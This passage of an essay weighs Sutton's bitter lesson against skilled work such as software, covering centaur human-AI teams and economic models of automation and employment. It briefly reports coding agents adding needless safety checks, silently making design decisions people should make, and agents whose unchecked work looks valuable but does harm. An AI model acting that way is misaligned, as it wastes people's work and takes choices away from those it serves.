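Breunig accepted Sutton's essay readily but was sceptical when Mollick extended it to companies. He doubts that most organisations can say clearly what they want, and a vague target makes it easier for a system to score well without doing what was intended. He adds that even with a clear target, the system needs data on what affects the result, or it can't identify what to change. A chess program has the full position, but a sales database may not record the phone call that saved a contract.

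Breunig's other objection is cost. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 model reached a breakthrough score on a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI-1, at a reported cost of about $30,000 per puzzle. In 2025 the company Sapient scored 40.3% on the same test with a model of only 27 million parameters, trained on about a thousand such puzzles. Breunig concludes that a cheap, narrow program is often the better choice, even if it is slightly less accurate.

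Cost is the weakest of these limits beyond the next few years, because it is the one Sutton expects to disappear. At his rate of improvement, a $30,000 computation would cost about $300 ten years later. But faster computers cannot replace a missing record of a phone call. The company could record more calls, but it would be limited by what people are willing to have recorded.

### Whether language models fit the lesson

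Language models improved largely because developers trained them with more computation, as Sutton's lesson would predict. But they learned from text that people had written. Anna Rogers (2026), who studies language processing, argues in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* that this makes them a poor example of success without human knowledge. She says that readers overlooked whose knowledge Sutton meant. He warned researchers against putting their own understanding into a program, which does not rule out training it on other people's knowledge.

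She thinks the comparison with games misled people. A chess program can generate any number of games, choose which positions to practise, and get equally reliable information from each. A model that learns from text is limited to what people have already written, and the quality of each text depends on why its author wrote it. Almost any large sample contains the common patterns, but there are endless rare ones, and developers don't know which of those a model has missed.

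Developers also pay for human knowledge directly. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who describes billions of dollars going to doctors and other experts who write questions and worked answers for training. Millidge compares this to expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from interviews with specialists. Today's experts instead supply examples of their reasoning, and the model learns the pattern from them.

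Rogers's objection is a strong account of where the models' abilities came from, but it gives less support to the idea that a person must keep working with the machine. A radiologist whose old reports helped to train a model has contributed to every diagnosis it makes, but that doesn't mean the hospital needs the radiologist to check them. Her argument does imply continuing work for people who produce new knowledge, because old text goes out of date as the world changes. She wants developers to trace which contributions a model used and to reward the people who made them.

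Sutton agrees with much of her diagnosis. He told Patel that language models use massive computation but are also a way of "putting in lots of human knowledge". He expected systems that learn from their own experience to replace them eventually, which would be another instance of the lesson. In an MIT lecture in May 2026, he said "we just have to see" whether that happens, according to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026). In August he told Sequoia Capital that the models were both a positive and a negative example of the lesson, because internet text had let them grow so much but its limits would later hold them back.

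Sutton and Rogers disagree about the remedy. Sutton wants an agent that acts, sees what happens and keeps learning after its release. Rogers replies that when an agent learns in the real world, its mistakes hurt other people, such as customers who have to deal with a chatbot while it learns. She also thinks that where human knowledge is itself the subject, a system will always need people to supply it. Patel suggests a compromise, in which a language model gives the agent a sensible starting point and the agent learns the rest from experience. Sutton sees nothing wrong with this in principle, but says that researchers who start from human knowledge have always failed to get beyond it.

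### Learning from checked results

The reinforcement learning that Amodei described already relies partly on results that a computer can check. A program checks each of the model's many attempts, by verifying every step of a proof or running tests on code, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Nobody has to write out the correct solution, so the model can learn methods that no person has shown it.

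This largely answers Rogers in mathematics and programming. She writes in her slides that synthetic text, meaning text that a model generates for training, "can improve representation of form, not content". In her view, it can teach the form of a good answer but can't supply new facts. That is persuasive when nothing checks the text, but a proof that passes a checker is correct whoever or whatever wrote it, and it may be new. According to The Decoder, Sutton counts AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for mathematics, and Claude Code among systems capable of "true discovery".

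He is much more hostile to synthetic data in general, which he called "a big mistake" in August. The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry's fix for running out of data ...* (2026) notes that this objection is weakest in maths and code, where answers can be checked. It also describes a 2024 finding by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues that models get worse when developers train them repeatedly on their own output. Matthias Gerstgrasser, Rylan Schaeffer and their co-authors found that this didn't happen if developers kept the human data and added the synthetic data to it. Their result therefore gives no reason to discard the human text.

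Human text also makes the checking useful. Suppose a model with random settings has a one-in-a-million chance of solving a problem. A thousand attempts will almost certainly all fail, so the model learns nothing. If training on human text raises the chance to one in a hundred, a thousand attempts will produce about ten successes to learn from. Relying on human text needn't require much new human work, however, because the text already exists and developers can build each model on the last.

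People are also needed, at least for now, to decide what the model should practise. Khurram Javed, Sutton's former student and co-founder, raised this at Sequoia Capital when he asked who would produce the synthetic data if all the engineers at the big AI companies went on holiday. Sutton's proposed design is meant to reduce this need by having agents set their own smaller goals, as a baby does with a toy. Those goals still serve some overall reward, and Sutton told Patel that the choice of reward is arbitrary. In chess the reward is winning, but in a job somebody has to choose it.

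That choice can go wrong even where checking is automatic. A payroll program may pass every test and still underpay people because the tests use last year's tax rates. More practice against those tests would only make the model better at passing them. Somebody has to notice that the law has changed, though another AI model might do that just as well as an accountant.

An essay on Econlib, an economics website, concluded in February 2026 that people now used their insight to steer systems that learn, rather than to encode intelligence. A reader replied that AI companies were trying to automate their own research, so people might soon do less of the steering. Sutton's four cases don't help settle this, because in all of them researchers had decided what counted as success before the machines began to improve.

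## The case that skilled work differs from chess

In most paid work, part of the job is finding out what would count as success, whereas the rules of chess define winning. Chess is also simpler than professional work because its rules are fixed, the board shows all the information, the result is known as soon as the game ends, without further work, and a program can practise without limit by playing itself. Software is a hard test of the argument that these differences matter, because programmers can at least run their code and see what happens. If the differences matter in software, they probably matter more in teaching or law.

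### Five ordinary software tasks

The rules of chess don't change while a program is learning to play, but the requirements for software can change after it is written. A hotel's booking site, for example, may take card payments through another company's service, which that company can alter or withdraw. A new law may also give guests the right to have their records deleted. Either change can make correct code wrong without anyone editing it.

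Chess has one agreed goal, but a request for a cancel button on a subscription service may have several. Customers want to leave with one click, the sales manager wants them to see a special offer first, and the support team wants fewer phone calls. A design can be better for customers but worse for the company, and nobody can work out which matters more by analyzing the code.

Often nobody knows the goal at the outset. *ai coding is based on a faulty premise* recalls that the Manifesto for Agile Software Development, a 2001 statement of principles, treated specifications at every level as suspect. It called for taking small steps and using the results of each to choose the next. Even a very capable agent can't work towards a goal from the start if the team will only discover it halfway through the project.

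A chess position shows a player everything that matters, apart from a few facts about earlier moves. If a company asks a coding agent to speed up a product page by storing prices for reuse, the agent can read all the code and still not learn how out of date a price can be. In *You have to beat the models at something*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke (2026) writes that agents now rarely make simple logical errors. They make errors of "ignorance", such as rewriting something that already exists elsewhere in the company's code, and of "paranoia", such as designing an elaborate system because they assume that data ten milliseconds old would be unacceptable. He compares these to the mistakes of a smart engineer who doesn't know the system. Someone who has worked on it for years knows which risks the company will accept.

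Chess players know the result as soon as the game ends. A programmer who designs a database for a shop's customer addresses can test today whether it stores and retrieves an address, but those tests won't show whether the design will cause trouble in two years, when the shop expands to a country with a different address format. By then a poor design may take months to fix, and nobody can rerun the two years with a different design to compare the results.

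Practice is also much slower than in chess, where a program can play millions of games against itself in six weeks. The designer of a sign-up form has to learn from visitors. Suppose 5% of a site's visitors sign up, and the designer hopes a new form will raise that to 5.5%. At the usual statistical standards, the site must show each version to about 32,000 people to tell such an improvement from chance. With 10,000 visitors a week, the test takes more than six weeks, and the designer learns only whether that one form is better.

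However, a difference from chess protects a person's role only if it handicaps the machine more than the person. Scarce feedback handicaps both, since programmers also have to wait two years to find out whether a database was well designed, and they need as many visitors as an AI agent does to test a form. Programmers do have an advantage over the agent for as long as they know things that nobody has written down. People's advantage in setting goals is different, because their wishes define success.

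### People as the source of the goal

Goedecke starts his November 2026 essay, *Les partenariats entre l'homme et l'IA visent l'alignement, pas la capacité*, from the usual comparison between software and centaur chess. His thesis, which is also the title, is that partnerships between people and AI are for alignment, not capability. Alignment here means that the work matches what people want. If he is right, chess is the wrong test, because it showed whether people improved the engine's moves. A person who supplies the goal can improve the result even if the machine is better at every step.

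An invented example shows how. An agent is building a staff timetable for a clinic and makes no technical mistakes. It still has to settle ten questions of preference, such as whether to pay for overtime or leave a quiet shift short of staff. It can guess the clinic manager's answer to seven of them with 99% reliability, but to the other three with only 60%. The chance that it gets all ten right is

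0.99⁷ × 0.6³ ≈ 0.20

If the agent asks the manager about the three doubtful questions, the chance rises to 0.99⁷, or about 0.93. Even if the manager cannot write code or draw up a decent timetable by hand, the team does far better than the agent alone, which is positive synergy by the definition used for chess teams.

The manager's decision to pay for overtime helps to settle what makes one timetable better than another, so a more capable agent doesn't make that decision wrong. A chess player who replaced an engine's move, by contrast, could be wrong about which move was better.

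People can still be wrong about what they want. The manager may ask for long shifts and regret it when the first timetable appears. Alex Ewerlöf (2026), in *Coding is NOT solved*, describes code as a by-product of reaching clarity and argues that people can't hand their understanding over to AI. For example, a programmer who writes the rules for a shop's discounts may notice that nobody has decided whether a customer can combine two discounts. If an agent picks an answer without asking, the owner may not learn there was a choice until customers complain.

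This is a good argument for paying attention to the choices in a program, but a weaker one for writing it by hand. Agents can build trial versions quickly, so the shop's owner could try three discount schemes in an afternoon and see which one they prefer. Ewerlöf himself accepts that nobody needs to read a prototype's code.

Some disagreements would remain even if an agent could predict everyone's wishes perfectly. *Morning of Theoretical Physics*, a blog post about a day of talks, reports that Anders Sandberg divided the alignment problem into what a system is for, whether it is safe and whether it is beneficial. He also asked who gets to decide what is beneficial. In the case of the cancel button, an agent might know exactly what the customers and the sales manager want and still not know whose wishes should prevail. The company could give the agent a rule for settling such conflicts, but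 somebody would have to choose the rule.

The argument's weakness is that it gives a reason to keep the people whose wishes count, and most of them are not programmers. If the clinic's manager can answer the agent's questions directly, the clinic does not need a programmer to pass the answers on. In his August essay, Goedecke suggests that one reason to keep a programmer is to translate what the models write. He thinks newer models have become better at coding but worse at writing, and that putting their compressed prose into good English takes someone who understands the technical problem.

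Goedecke gives two explanations for the bad writing. Developers can grade code and mathematics automatically, but not prose, and they have cared much more about capability than about communication. The first counts against Amodei's view that skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to uncheckable ones, though the evidence is one engineer's taste in prose. The second suggests that the problem could go away if developers made good writing a priority. Goedecke thinks they could in principle hire graders with good taste, although he sees obstacles.

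### Tools that leave people a choice

People can supply the goal only if the tool lets them. In *Fragments* (Fowler, 2026), a note on a colleague's project lists the habits of AI coding assistants, including making design decisions silently and forgetting constraints in the middle of a conversation. If an agent chooses between the customers and the sales manager and hides that choice in two thousand lines of code, it takes the decision away from the people it affects.

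In *A Better Way to Think About AI*, published in The Atlantic in August 2025, the economist David Autor and James Manyika of Google argued that an AI tool can't automate a task and collaborate on it at the same time. They also argued that a tool built to automate a task that fails at it makes a bad collaborator, because it interferes with the expert's own skill. Their argument implies that people who want an AI partner shouldn't just add a human checker to a machine built to work alone. The rule has exceptions, since freestyle players did roughly this with chess engines and it worked for some years.

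In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) argue that developers can choose whether to build machines that work with people or replace them. They think too much research aims at full automation and too little at increasing what teams of people and models can do together. If developers do have this choice, the length of the centaur period in other work depends partly on decisions they have yet to make. But a business will buy the more collaborative tool only if it produces better or cheaper results, or if customers or the law require a person to take part. The argument is therefore strongest for work with unclear goals, where a tool that consults people should do better.

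### Whether software had reached its centaur period

In *Software's Centaur Era*, from May 2026, Richard Marmorstein argued that software had not yet reached its centaur phase, because agents left alone on long projects went wrong. He thought programmers' jobs would last as long as a team that included a person outperformed an agent working alone. Amodei also thought people were still useful, but he had said three months earlier that the centaur phase had already begun.

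Marmorstein's description of agents quickly became outdated. At the start of 2026, Goedecke considered engineers better than models at making working changes to large codebases, but by August he no longer did. Programmer Simon Willison's *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* (2026) identifies three major jumps in the abilities of models and coding agents in the year to November 2026. The first came with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, before Marmorstein wrote.

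Willison (2026) also quotes a video for investors in which Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes moving the company's Claude models to chips made by AMD. Such a move used to take dozens of engineers months. Brown says Anthropic's model Mythos did it in three days with "basically no human intervention". The task was large but unusually close to chess, because Claude already ran on other chips and engineers could compare the new version's output with the existing version's. An agent that can do this may still go wrong on a project of the same size whose purpose keeps changing.

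Software has therefore probably entered the period that Marmorstein thought was still to come. That doesn't refute his claim about jobs, but it makes the length of the period matter sooner. In chess games of an hour or two, the period lasted about ten years.

In *What Remains of Software Engineering*, Chris Paxton (2026) wrote in late November that agents had become extremely good at writing code, yet people still seemed to have an important role. He thought the gap between good and poor software engineers had never looked wider. If people no longer affected the result, engineers with the same agents should produce much the same work, so a wide gap would mean that the person still matters. But it wouldn't show that the person helps, because good engineers may be improving the agents' work or poor ones may be spoiling it. Paxton also offers an impression rather than a measurement.

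### Models that fail at easy things

Language models are also more uneven in ability than chess engines. An engine that beats the world champion also handles the positions that beginners find easy, apart from rare cases such as locked positions. A language model, however, can solve a hard programming problem and then explain its solution badly, as Goedecke complains.

A high average score can hide where a model is weak. Suppose a model answers 95% of questions correctly. If its errors are random, it will answer the same question correctly five times in a row about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). If all its errors come from one kind of question, it will keep failing on that kind however often it is asked, but be reliable on everything else.

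An agent can catch many of its random errors, which are hard for a person to anticipate, by repeating the task and comparing the answers. Errors that cluster in one kind of task may recur however many times the agent repeats it, but a person can learn where to look for them. A programmer who knows that agents tend to add needless safety checks, for example, could look for those first.

This gives people a useful job today but is a poor basis for a permanent one, because developers can look for such weaknesses and train the next model to avoid them. A known weakness can still last for years, as the ring attack in Go shows.

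### Which differences are shrinking

Only one of the five differences gives people an advantage that better machines could not remove.

| Difference from chess | Is it shrinking? | Would it favour people over a perfect machine? |
|---|---|---|
| Rules that change | No | No, since people have to adapt too |
| No single agreed goal | Partly | Yes, where people have not decided or disagree |
| Missing information | Yes | Only where people keep it to themselves |
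| Slow and costly verdicts | Yes, for many tasks | No, since people wait for them too |
| Little chance to practise | Yes for code, less for customers' behaviour | No, since people need the same customers |

The rules will change however capable AI becomes, because laws and payment services will change. But an AI agent that reads the payment company's notice on the day it appears may update the hotel's site before a programmer has read the notice.

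Missing information is the easiest difference to reduce, because companies can write more of it down. Fowler describes Lattice, an open-source framework by Rahul Garg that keeps a growing record of a project's standards in a folder for the coding assistant. A team could add a line whenever a reviewer corrects the agent, so nobody has to repeat the correction. Goedecke expects errors of ignorance and paranoia to persist until models can keep learning on the job or take in far more text at once, but a good written record should prevent some of them sooner. He also warns against using one agent to review another, since both lack the same knowledge and reviewers tend to invent small faults. A shared record would help with the missing knowledge but not with the invented faults.

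Automatic checking is spreading too. In November 2026 Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Anthropic later used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196* (2026). The first version was too long for anyone to read closely, but the computer could still check it.

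Cheap agents can also speed up some judgments that used to take years. A shop choosing a database design could have agents build three, add support for a second country to each, and see which needs the fewest changes. This would test only the future changes somebody had thought of, but it would be much better than waiting. Practice on customers is harder to speed up. A designer could use simulated visitors to rule out the worst sign-up forms, but would still need real visitors to find out whether the simulation was accurate.

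Agents can keep people involved by asking about their goals, or they can learn to predict those goals, which reduces what people add. If the clinic's agent could guess each of the three doubtful answers correctly 95% of the time, it would get all ten right about 80% of the time without help. The manager's answers would then raise that chance by 13 percentage points instead of 73. But better prediction can't supply an answer the manager hasn't settled on yet, or resolve a disagreement between two managers.

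People may become worse at supplying goals if they stop doing the work. Thinking Machines' *The Future Worth Building Is Human* (2026) argues that people gain the judgement to direct AI through continuous contact with the work, and that shaping its goals is also continuous. The company develops tools for customising models, so it has a commercial reason to make this argument. But the claim is plausible, and it makes the human role less secure than it appears in the table. A manager who has not drawn up a timetable for five years may have only a vague idea of what they want from the next one, and may accept whatever the agent proposes.

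Susam Pal (2026) observes in *Deep Blue* that chess players can take comfort in knowing that people still play each other and become famous for it. Software developers have less of this comfort, because most people treat a program as a utility rather than a sport or an art. A customer who gets the right program has little reason to care whether a person helped to write it.

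## What economics says about jobs when machines do most of the task

A programmer can be worse than a machine at writing software and still have a job, even if customers don't care whether a person wrote it. Whether the job survives also depends on what else it involves, how much more software people buy when it gets cheaper, and what the machine costs to run. Economists have used models of all these factors to explain how a job can survive and when it disappears.

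### Bottlenecks and demand

In Coey's bottleneck model, a firm's output Y is the smaller of A, the work AI can do, and B, the work it can't:

Y = min(A, B)

Suppose a product needs six hours of task A and two hours of task B. Someone working an eight-hour day finishes one. If AI does task A for free, the same person spends the whole day on task B and finishes four.

Coey doesn't say how this affects employment, but we can work it out. Suppose a firm sells 100 products a day and employs 100 people, who each make one a day. If each person could make four, the firm would need 25 people for the same sales, 100 if sales quadrupled, and 200 if they grew eightfold.

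Sales depend on how far the price falls and how strongly buyers respond. Economists measure this response by the elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which sales rise for each 1% fall in price. The economist Alex Imas explains in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that cheaper production leads to more hiring if the elasticity is above 1 and to fewer jobs if it is below 1. The table applies this rule to the invented firm as AI takes over B as well. It assumes the price falls in proportion to the hours of human work in each product.

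| Human hours per product | Products per person per day | Jobs if elasticity is 0.5 | Jobs if elasticity is 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 4 | 50 | 200 |
| 1 | 8 | 35 | 283 |
| ¼ | 32 | 18 | 566 |
| 0 | no people needed | 0 | 0 |

In the last column, employment grows until AI takes over the final quarter of an hour, and then it drops to zero. Hiring figures would have given no warning. Few industries are likely to get that far, because people eventually have enough of most things. In 1900 about 40% of American workers were in farming, and now fewer than 2% are, though Americans eat at least as much, as Imas notes in *What will be scarce?*

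Coey expects firms to remove the bottlenecks "one by one", because removing each one brings a larger gain as the others disappear. In the example, halving the time B takes while people still did A would have cut the work from eight hours to seven and raised output by 14%. Once A takes no time, the same improvement in B doubles output. Coey counts knowing what to produce, and having the trust and authority to get colleagues to agree, as part of B. Those skills resemble the goal-setting that makes programming unlike chess, and firms now have a stronger reason to automate them.

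### When the quality of one task affects the rest

In Coey's model a person is useful because there isn't enough B. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add that a person may also do B better once a machine has taken over A. The name comes from the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In a job of this kind, one bad part ruins the whole, so output is the product of the quality of each task:

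Y = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

In a simple example, a worker divides a day equally among four tasks and achieves a quality of 1 on each. Quality rises in proportion to the time spent, so with only two tasks the worker achieves 2 on each. A machine does any task at quality θ. The table shows total output, ignoring the machine's cost.

| Tasks the machine does | Output if θ = 0.8 | Output if θ = 1 | Output if θ = 5 |
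|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 11.9 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 4.0 | 100 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 500 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 625 |

Suppose a job has four tasks, and output is the product of their qualities. A worker who splits the day evenly does each task at a quality of 1. If a slightly worse machine takes over two of the tasks, output still more than doubles, because the worker has twice as long for each of the other two. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism, and find that it can raise a worker's income. But a worker who spends all day on one task reaches a quality of 4, so if the machine's quality is higher than that, the firm gets more output by giving it all four tasks.

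The example makes the worker look safer than most real workers are. It assumes that extra time always improves quality, but once an invoice is correct, more time can't improve it. Even where extra time helps, higher quality protects jobs only if customers want more of the product. Gans's *The Last Ten Per Cent* applies the model to Amodei's remark about people doing the last 10% of a job. Lawyers who no longer review routine documents might spend the time on strategy and attract more clients, or there might be less legal work and fewer lawyers.

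The number of tasks matters too. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) assumes that a job disappears only when machines can do all its core tasks. If machines can do a share β of all tasks, and a job consists of τ core tasks drawn at random, the chance that they can do the entire job is

β^τ

If machines can do 90% of tasks, and those tasks are spread randomly across jobs, machines can do every core task in 81% of jobs with two core tasks but in only 12% of jobs with twenty. If machines can do 99% of tasks, those figures rise to 98% and 82%. Real jobs with many tasks are probably less safe than this, because the tasks within a job resemble each other and a machine that learns one may soon learn the rest.

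Imas therefore worries more about long-haul truck drivers than about management consultants, although consultants rank higher on the usual measures of exposure to AI. A trucking firm that automates driving saves nearly the whole wage. A consultancy that automates slides still needs the consultant to talk to clients, so it has less reason to pay for the change. A reader of the essay pointed out that consultants could still lose their jobs abruptly. They become more valuable as their other tasks are automated, but once only one task is left, automating it saves the entire salary. Gans and Goldfarb's finding that firms may have to automate several tasks at once also suggests that job losses could be abrupt.

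Good pay among the remaining workers wouldn't be reassuring either. In the post-labour model, total pay falls as automation nears completion because fewer people have jobs, but average pay among those still working doesn't necessarily fall.

Pay and employment can also move in opposite directions because automation changes how many people can do a job. Autor and Thompson compare how computers changed the work of accounting clerks and stock clerks. Software took over the routine parts of accounting clerks' work, which left harder tasks that fewer people could do, and wages rose. For stock clerks, it took over the parts that required skill, so more people could do the job and wages fell. Coding agents could have either effect. If they take over routine changes to code, the remaining programmers will need more expertise. If they take over the difficult programming and leave programmers to talk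 with customers, many more people could do the job, and pay could fall even as the number of programmers grew.

### Comparative advantage and cheap machines

Someone who is worse than a machine at everything can still earn a living while machine time is scarce. This is because of comparative advantage, the principle that total output is highest when each task goes to the person or machine that gives up the least other output by doing it.

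In a hypothetical example, an AI system can draft 20 contracts or answer 40 letters in an hour, while a person can draft one contract or answer 10 letters. In the time it takes to answer a letter, the AI could draft half a contract, but the person could draft only a tenth of one. If the person spends an hour answering 10 letters, the AI saves 15 minutes, which is enough time to draft five more contracts. The firm therefore gains more than if the person had spent the hour drafting one contract.

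But the firm can also buy more machine time. If that costs $200 an hour, the 10 letters save the firm $50 of machine time, so it won't pay the person more than $50 for the hour. By Sutton's rule of thumb, computation becomes about a hundred times cheaper in ten years. The AI would then cost $2 an hour, and the person's hour would be worth 50 cents to the firm.

An hour's pay of fifty cents would still buy five contracts, because the cost of having the AI draft one has fallen from $10 to 10 cents. But rent may not have fallen at all, and people need somewhere to live more than they need contracts. Comparative advantage guarantees that a firm would hire a person at some wage, but that wage may be too low to live on.

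In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo modelled how AI could affect a whole economy. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, explains that the AI in this model can do any task given enough computation, and that wages settle at the cost of the computation needed to replace the worker. According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), total wages in the model never fall below their level before such AI, but their share of all income shrinks towards zero, so nearly all the growth goes to the owners of computers.

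This result is too reassuring, because individual workers can lose even if total wages hold up, and Bara's version of the model has only two inputs, labour and computation. Data centres also need land and electricity, and if they bid up the price of both, wages could buy less than before. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) is more pessimistic. It finds that, with fixed amounts of labour and capital, automation raises wages at first and then lowers them once labour is no longer scarce compared with capital.

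Bara argues that physical work could delay this, because moving and handling objects takes far more computation than reasoning does. In his example, the economy depends equally on mental and physical work, and available computation grows by 22% a year. AI takes over the mental work after about 11.5 years and the physical work after about 92. Workers' share of income falls from 100% to 50%, and then to zero. At Sutton's faster growth rate, the times are roughly 5 and 40 years. If machines could never do some essential physical task, workers' share would stay at 50%. Programmers would benefit only if they retrained for physical work, and they would be competing with everyone else who had done the same.

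*Some Simple Economics of AGI* disagrees with Restrepo about what would hold the economy back. It argues that the scarce resource will be people's ability to check what AI agents have done, and that unchecked agents will produce work that looks valuable but does harm. If so, checking is a bottleneck task, and people who do it will be in demand. That demand will last only if machines can't learn to check each other's work reliably.

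### Whether firms can choose to assist people

The models above mostly take the technology as given and describe its effects on workers. Unger and Narayanan think developers can choose what kind of AI to build. They trace the industry's preference for full automation to economic incentives and the culture of computer science, and they propose research on systems designed to work with people.

One of Unger and Narayanan's proposals is the "white-box agent", which shows its sources, assumptions and uncertainties as it works, so that a person can step in before it finishes. To build one, developers need records of how people do a job, as well as the finished results. Public code repositories provide such records for software by preserving each revision, but law and medicine mostly lack them. Unger and Narayanan imagine a world where open-source software never existed and coding agents produce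 only compiled programs, which people can't easily read. They think programmers would then find it much harder to work with the agents, which would replace them instead of making them more capable. They also want faster agents, because someone who waits 20 minutes for each answer can delegate work but can't have a conversation.

The comparison with software is a good argument that design affects what people can contribute, but a weaker argument that readable agents protect jobs, because agents have taken over more work in programming than in any other field. A record of each step of a lawyer's work could help an agent explain itself, but it could also help the agent work without the lawyer. Unger and Narayanan acknowledge that companies are already collecting such records for automation.

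*AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) proposes changing the incentives through benchmarks, the tests that developers compete on. Most benchmarks score a model working alone. One that measured synergy would reward developers whose models improved the human-AI team's performance, though developers would care about that benchmark only if their customers did.

Sometimes the cheapest choice is to leave people part of the work. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) models visual tasks, such as inspecting products. Most of the tasks worth automating at all were cheapest when AI handled the predictable cases and people did the rest, because the last improvements in accuracy cost too much. But more automation became worthwhile when many firms shared the cost by renting the same AI service. Firms usually rent language models this way, so cost may not keep people involved for long.

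On the opposing view, full automation will come whatever designers prefer. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which machines improve at each task as data accumulates. The economy approaches full automation from any starting point, and all income eventually goes to capital, even if tasks depend on each other as they do in Coey's model. The result describes a distant limit and gives no dates. It also requires enough data about every task to make machines as productive as necessary, and some tasks may never supply that much.

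Competition could also push firms to automate more than is best for them as a group, even if their managers understand the problem. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) describes firms that each save money by replacing workers with AI, while the workers who lose income buy less from all of them. If a hundred equal firms share a market, a firm that lays off workers keeps all the savings but bears only 1% of the resulting lost sales.

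*The Reverse Big Push* (2026) describes a related trap, in which a firm can use the same AI model either to replace staff or to help them produce more. Helping them is profitable only if there are enough customers for the extra output, and layoffs at other firms reduce the number of customers. A firm that expects others to automate can therefore have more reason to automate too. Both arguments depend on laid-off workers failing to find equally good jobs, which isn't certain. They support Unger and Narayanan's claim that more than one outcome is possible, but suggest that a single firm has little influence over which one occurs. Taxes or rules that apply to all firms could have more.

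### Chess as an occupation

Chess players have worked alongside superior machines for longer than almost any other profession. *Why Computers Didn't Ruin Chess (And Why They Might Yet)* says, without giving figures, that more people play than ever and that audiences and prize funds have grown since 1997. The game's popularity is good evidence that people still want to watch people play, but it is poor evidence of how many can play for a living, because one broadcast of the world championship can serve any number of viewers.

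An article in The New Atlantis from about 2019 describes elite chess as largely "an exercise in IT management", in which players run engines day and night and choose what they analyse. The Hungarian grandmaster Judit Polgár recalled preparing from paper as a child, and said that by the early 2000s anyone who didn't use an engine fell behind. She also learned from engines that many of her creative ideas weren't good. Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, then ranked sixth in the world, warned that players who get used to reading an engine's lines don't think properly during a game.

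Professional chess players use engines to prepare for a game but not while playing it. Their preparation resembles centaur chess, except that its purpose is to improve their own play. It does not matter whether an engine could have chosen better moves in the game.

Engines also made chess easier to sell, because most viewers can't judge a position between two grandmasters but can follow a score that shows who is ahead. The score also lets them see a mistake before the player notices it. Steinar Gunderson, who ran a popular website with live engine analysis, told The New Atlantis that chess on Norwegian television depended on such analysis as well as on Magnus Carlsen, the Norwegian world champion at the time.

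In August 2018 Chess.com ran a tournament for two dozen engines and streamed it on Twitch for a month. The engines played far better than any person, but the tournament didn't replace the human championship that November.

The effect on chess teaching is less clear. An engine lets amateurs check their games without paying anyone, which must have taken some work from teachers. But it shows which move was better without explaining why, and a pupil who relies on it may stop thinking. Pupils still need a teacher to explain the move, at least until language models can do it reliably.

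Engine help during a game counts as cheating because spectators pay to see what a player can find under pressure, and a move copied from an engine doesn't show that. It would also spoil the competition, since being better at chess gave players little advantage in the centaur games that Krakowski and colleagues studied. Chess can ban engines because nobody needs the best move for anything outside the game, but a hospital that banned an accurate diagnostic program to keep the work interesting would harm its patients.

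### Selling a performance or a result

In *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects many jobs to survive in what he calls the relational sector, where human involvement is part of what the customer buys. He includes teachers, nurses, therapists, childcare workers, trainers and clergy. As AI makes other goods cheaper, people will have more money left over, and he expects them to spend much of it on these services. Mollick makes a similar point when he distinguishes selling an output from selling a process.

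Imas has some evidence that people value human work for its own sake. He and Graelin Mandel asked people to bid for art prints and varied how much AI had supposedly contributed and how many copies existed. Being the only copy raised the value of a human-made print by 44%, compared with 21% for an AI-generated one. He also points to Starbucks, which automated more of its work, decided this was a mistake, and began hiring more baristas per shop.

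Art prints are a favourable case because buyers of art often care who made it. Starbucks is one company, and its customers may have disliked slow or impersonal service more than automation. Imas's evidence on spending is broader. American households in the top fifth by income spend about 4.3 times as much as those in the bottom fifth, and the gap is wider for restaurants, entertainment and education. But good machine substitutes for teachers and waiters have hardly existed until now, so these figures don't show that richer people would insist on a person if a machine were equally good and much cheaper.

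Many professions sell both results and human attention. A patient may want a nurse to be a person but not care whether a person reads the scan. Someone getting divorced may want a lawyer's sympathy, but the settlement agreement only has to be correct. In bookkeeping and most software work, clients pay mostly for results. A programmer who sits with a clinic's staff and helps them work out what they need is also selling some human attention, but the clinic may not pay extra for it.

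Work in the relational sector could employ far more people than competitive chess does. A nurse can look after only a few patients at once, so more demand for nursing requires more nurses. Hiring them requires patients or governments with money to pay them. Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three US presidents, wants to use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in care, education and public services. Imas doesn't expect workers to keep their present share of income, but he does expect the share to stay above zero.

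### What hiring figures show so far

The strongest sign that office work is already shrinking comes from a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, which helps workers adapt to AI. Irwin and Brown write in the report that the US has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million (about 4.5%) fewer than if employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. They attribute the 1.5 million shortfall more to reduced hiring than to layoffs. White-collar employment has fallen by some 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

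According to the report, AI may not explain all of this. Higher interest rates discourage hiring, and many companies hired too many people during the pandemic. The estimated shortfall also assumes that the earlier trend would have continued. The decline began well before the big improvements in coding agents that Willison dates from November 2025, so AI is unlikely to have caused most of the early losses.

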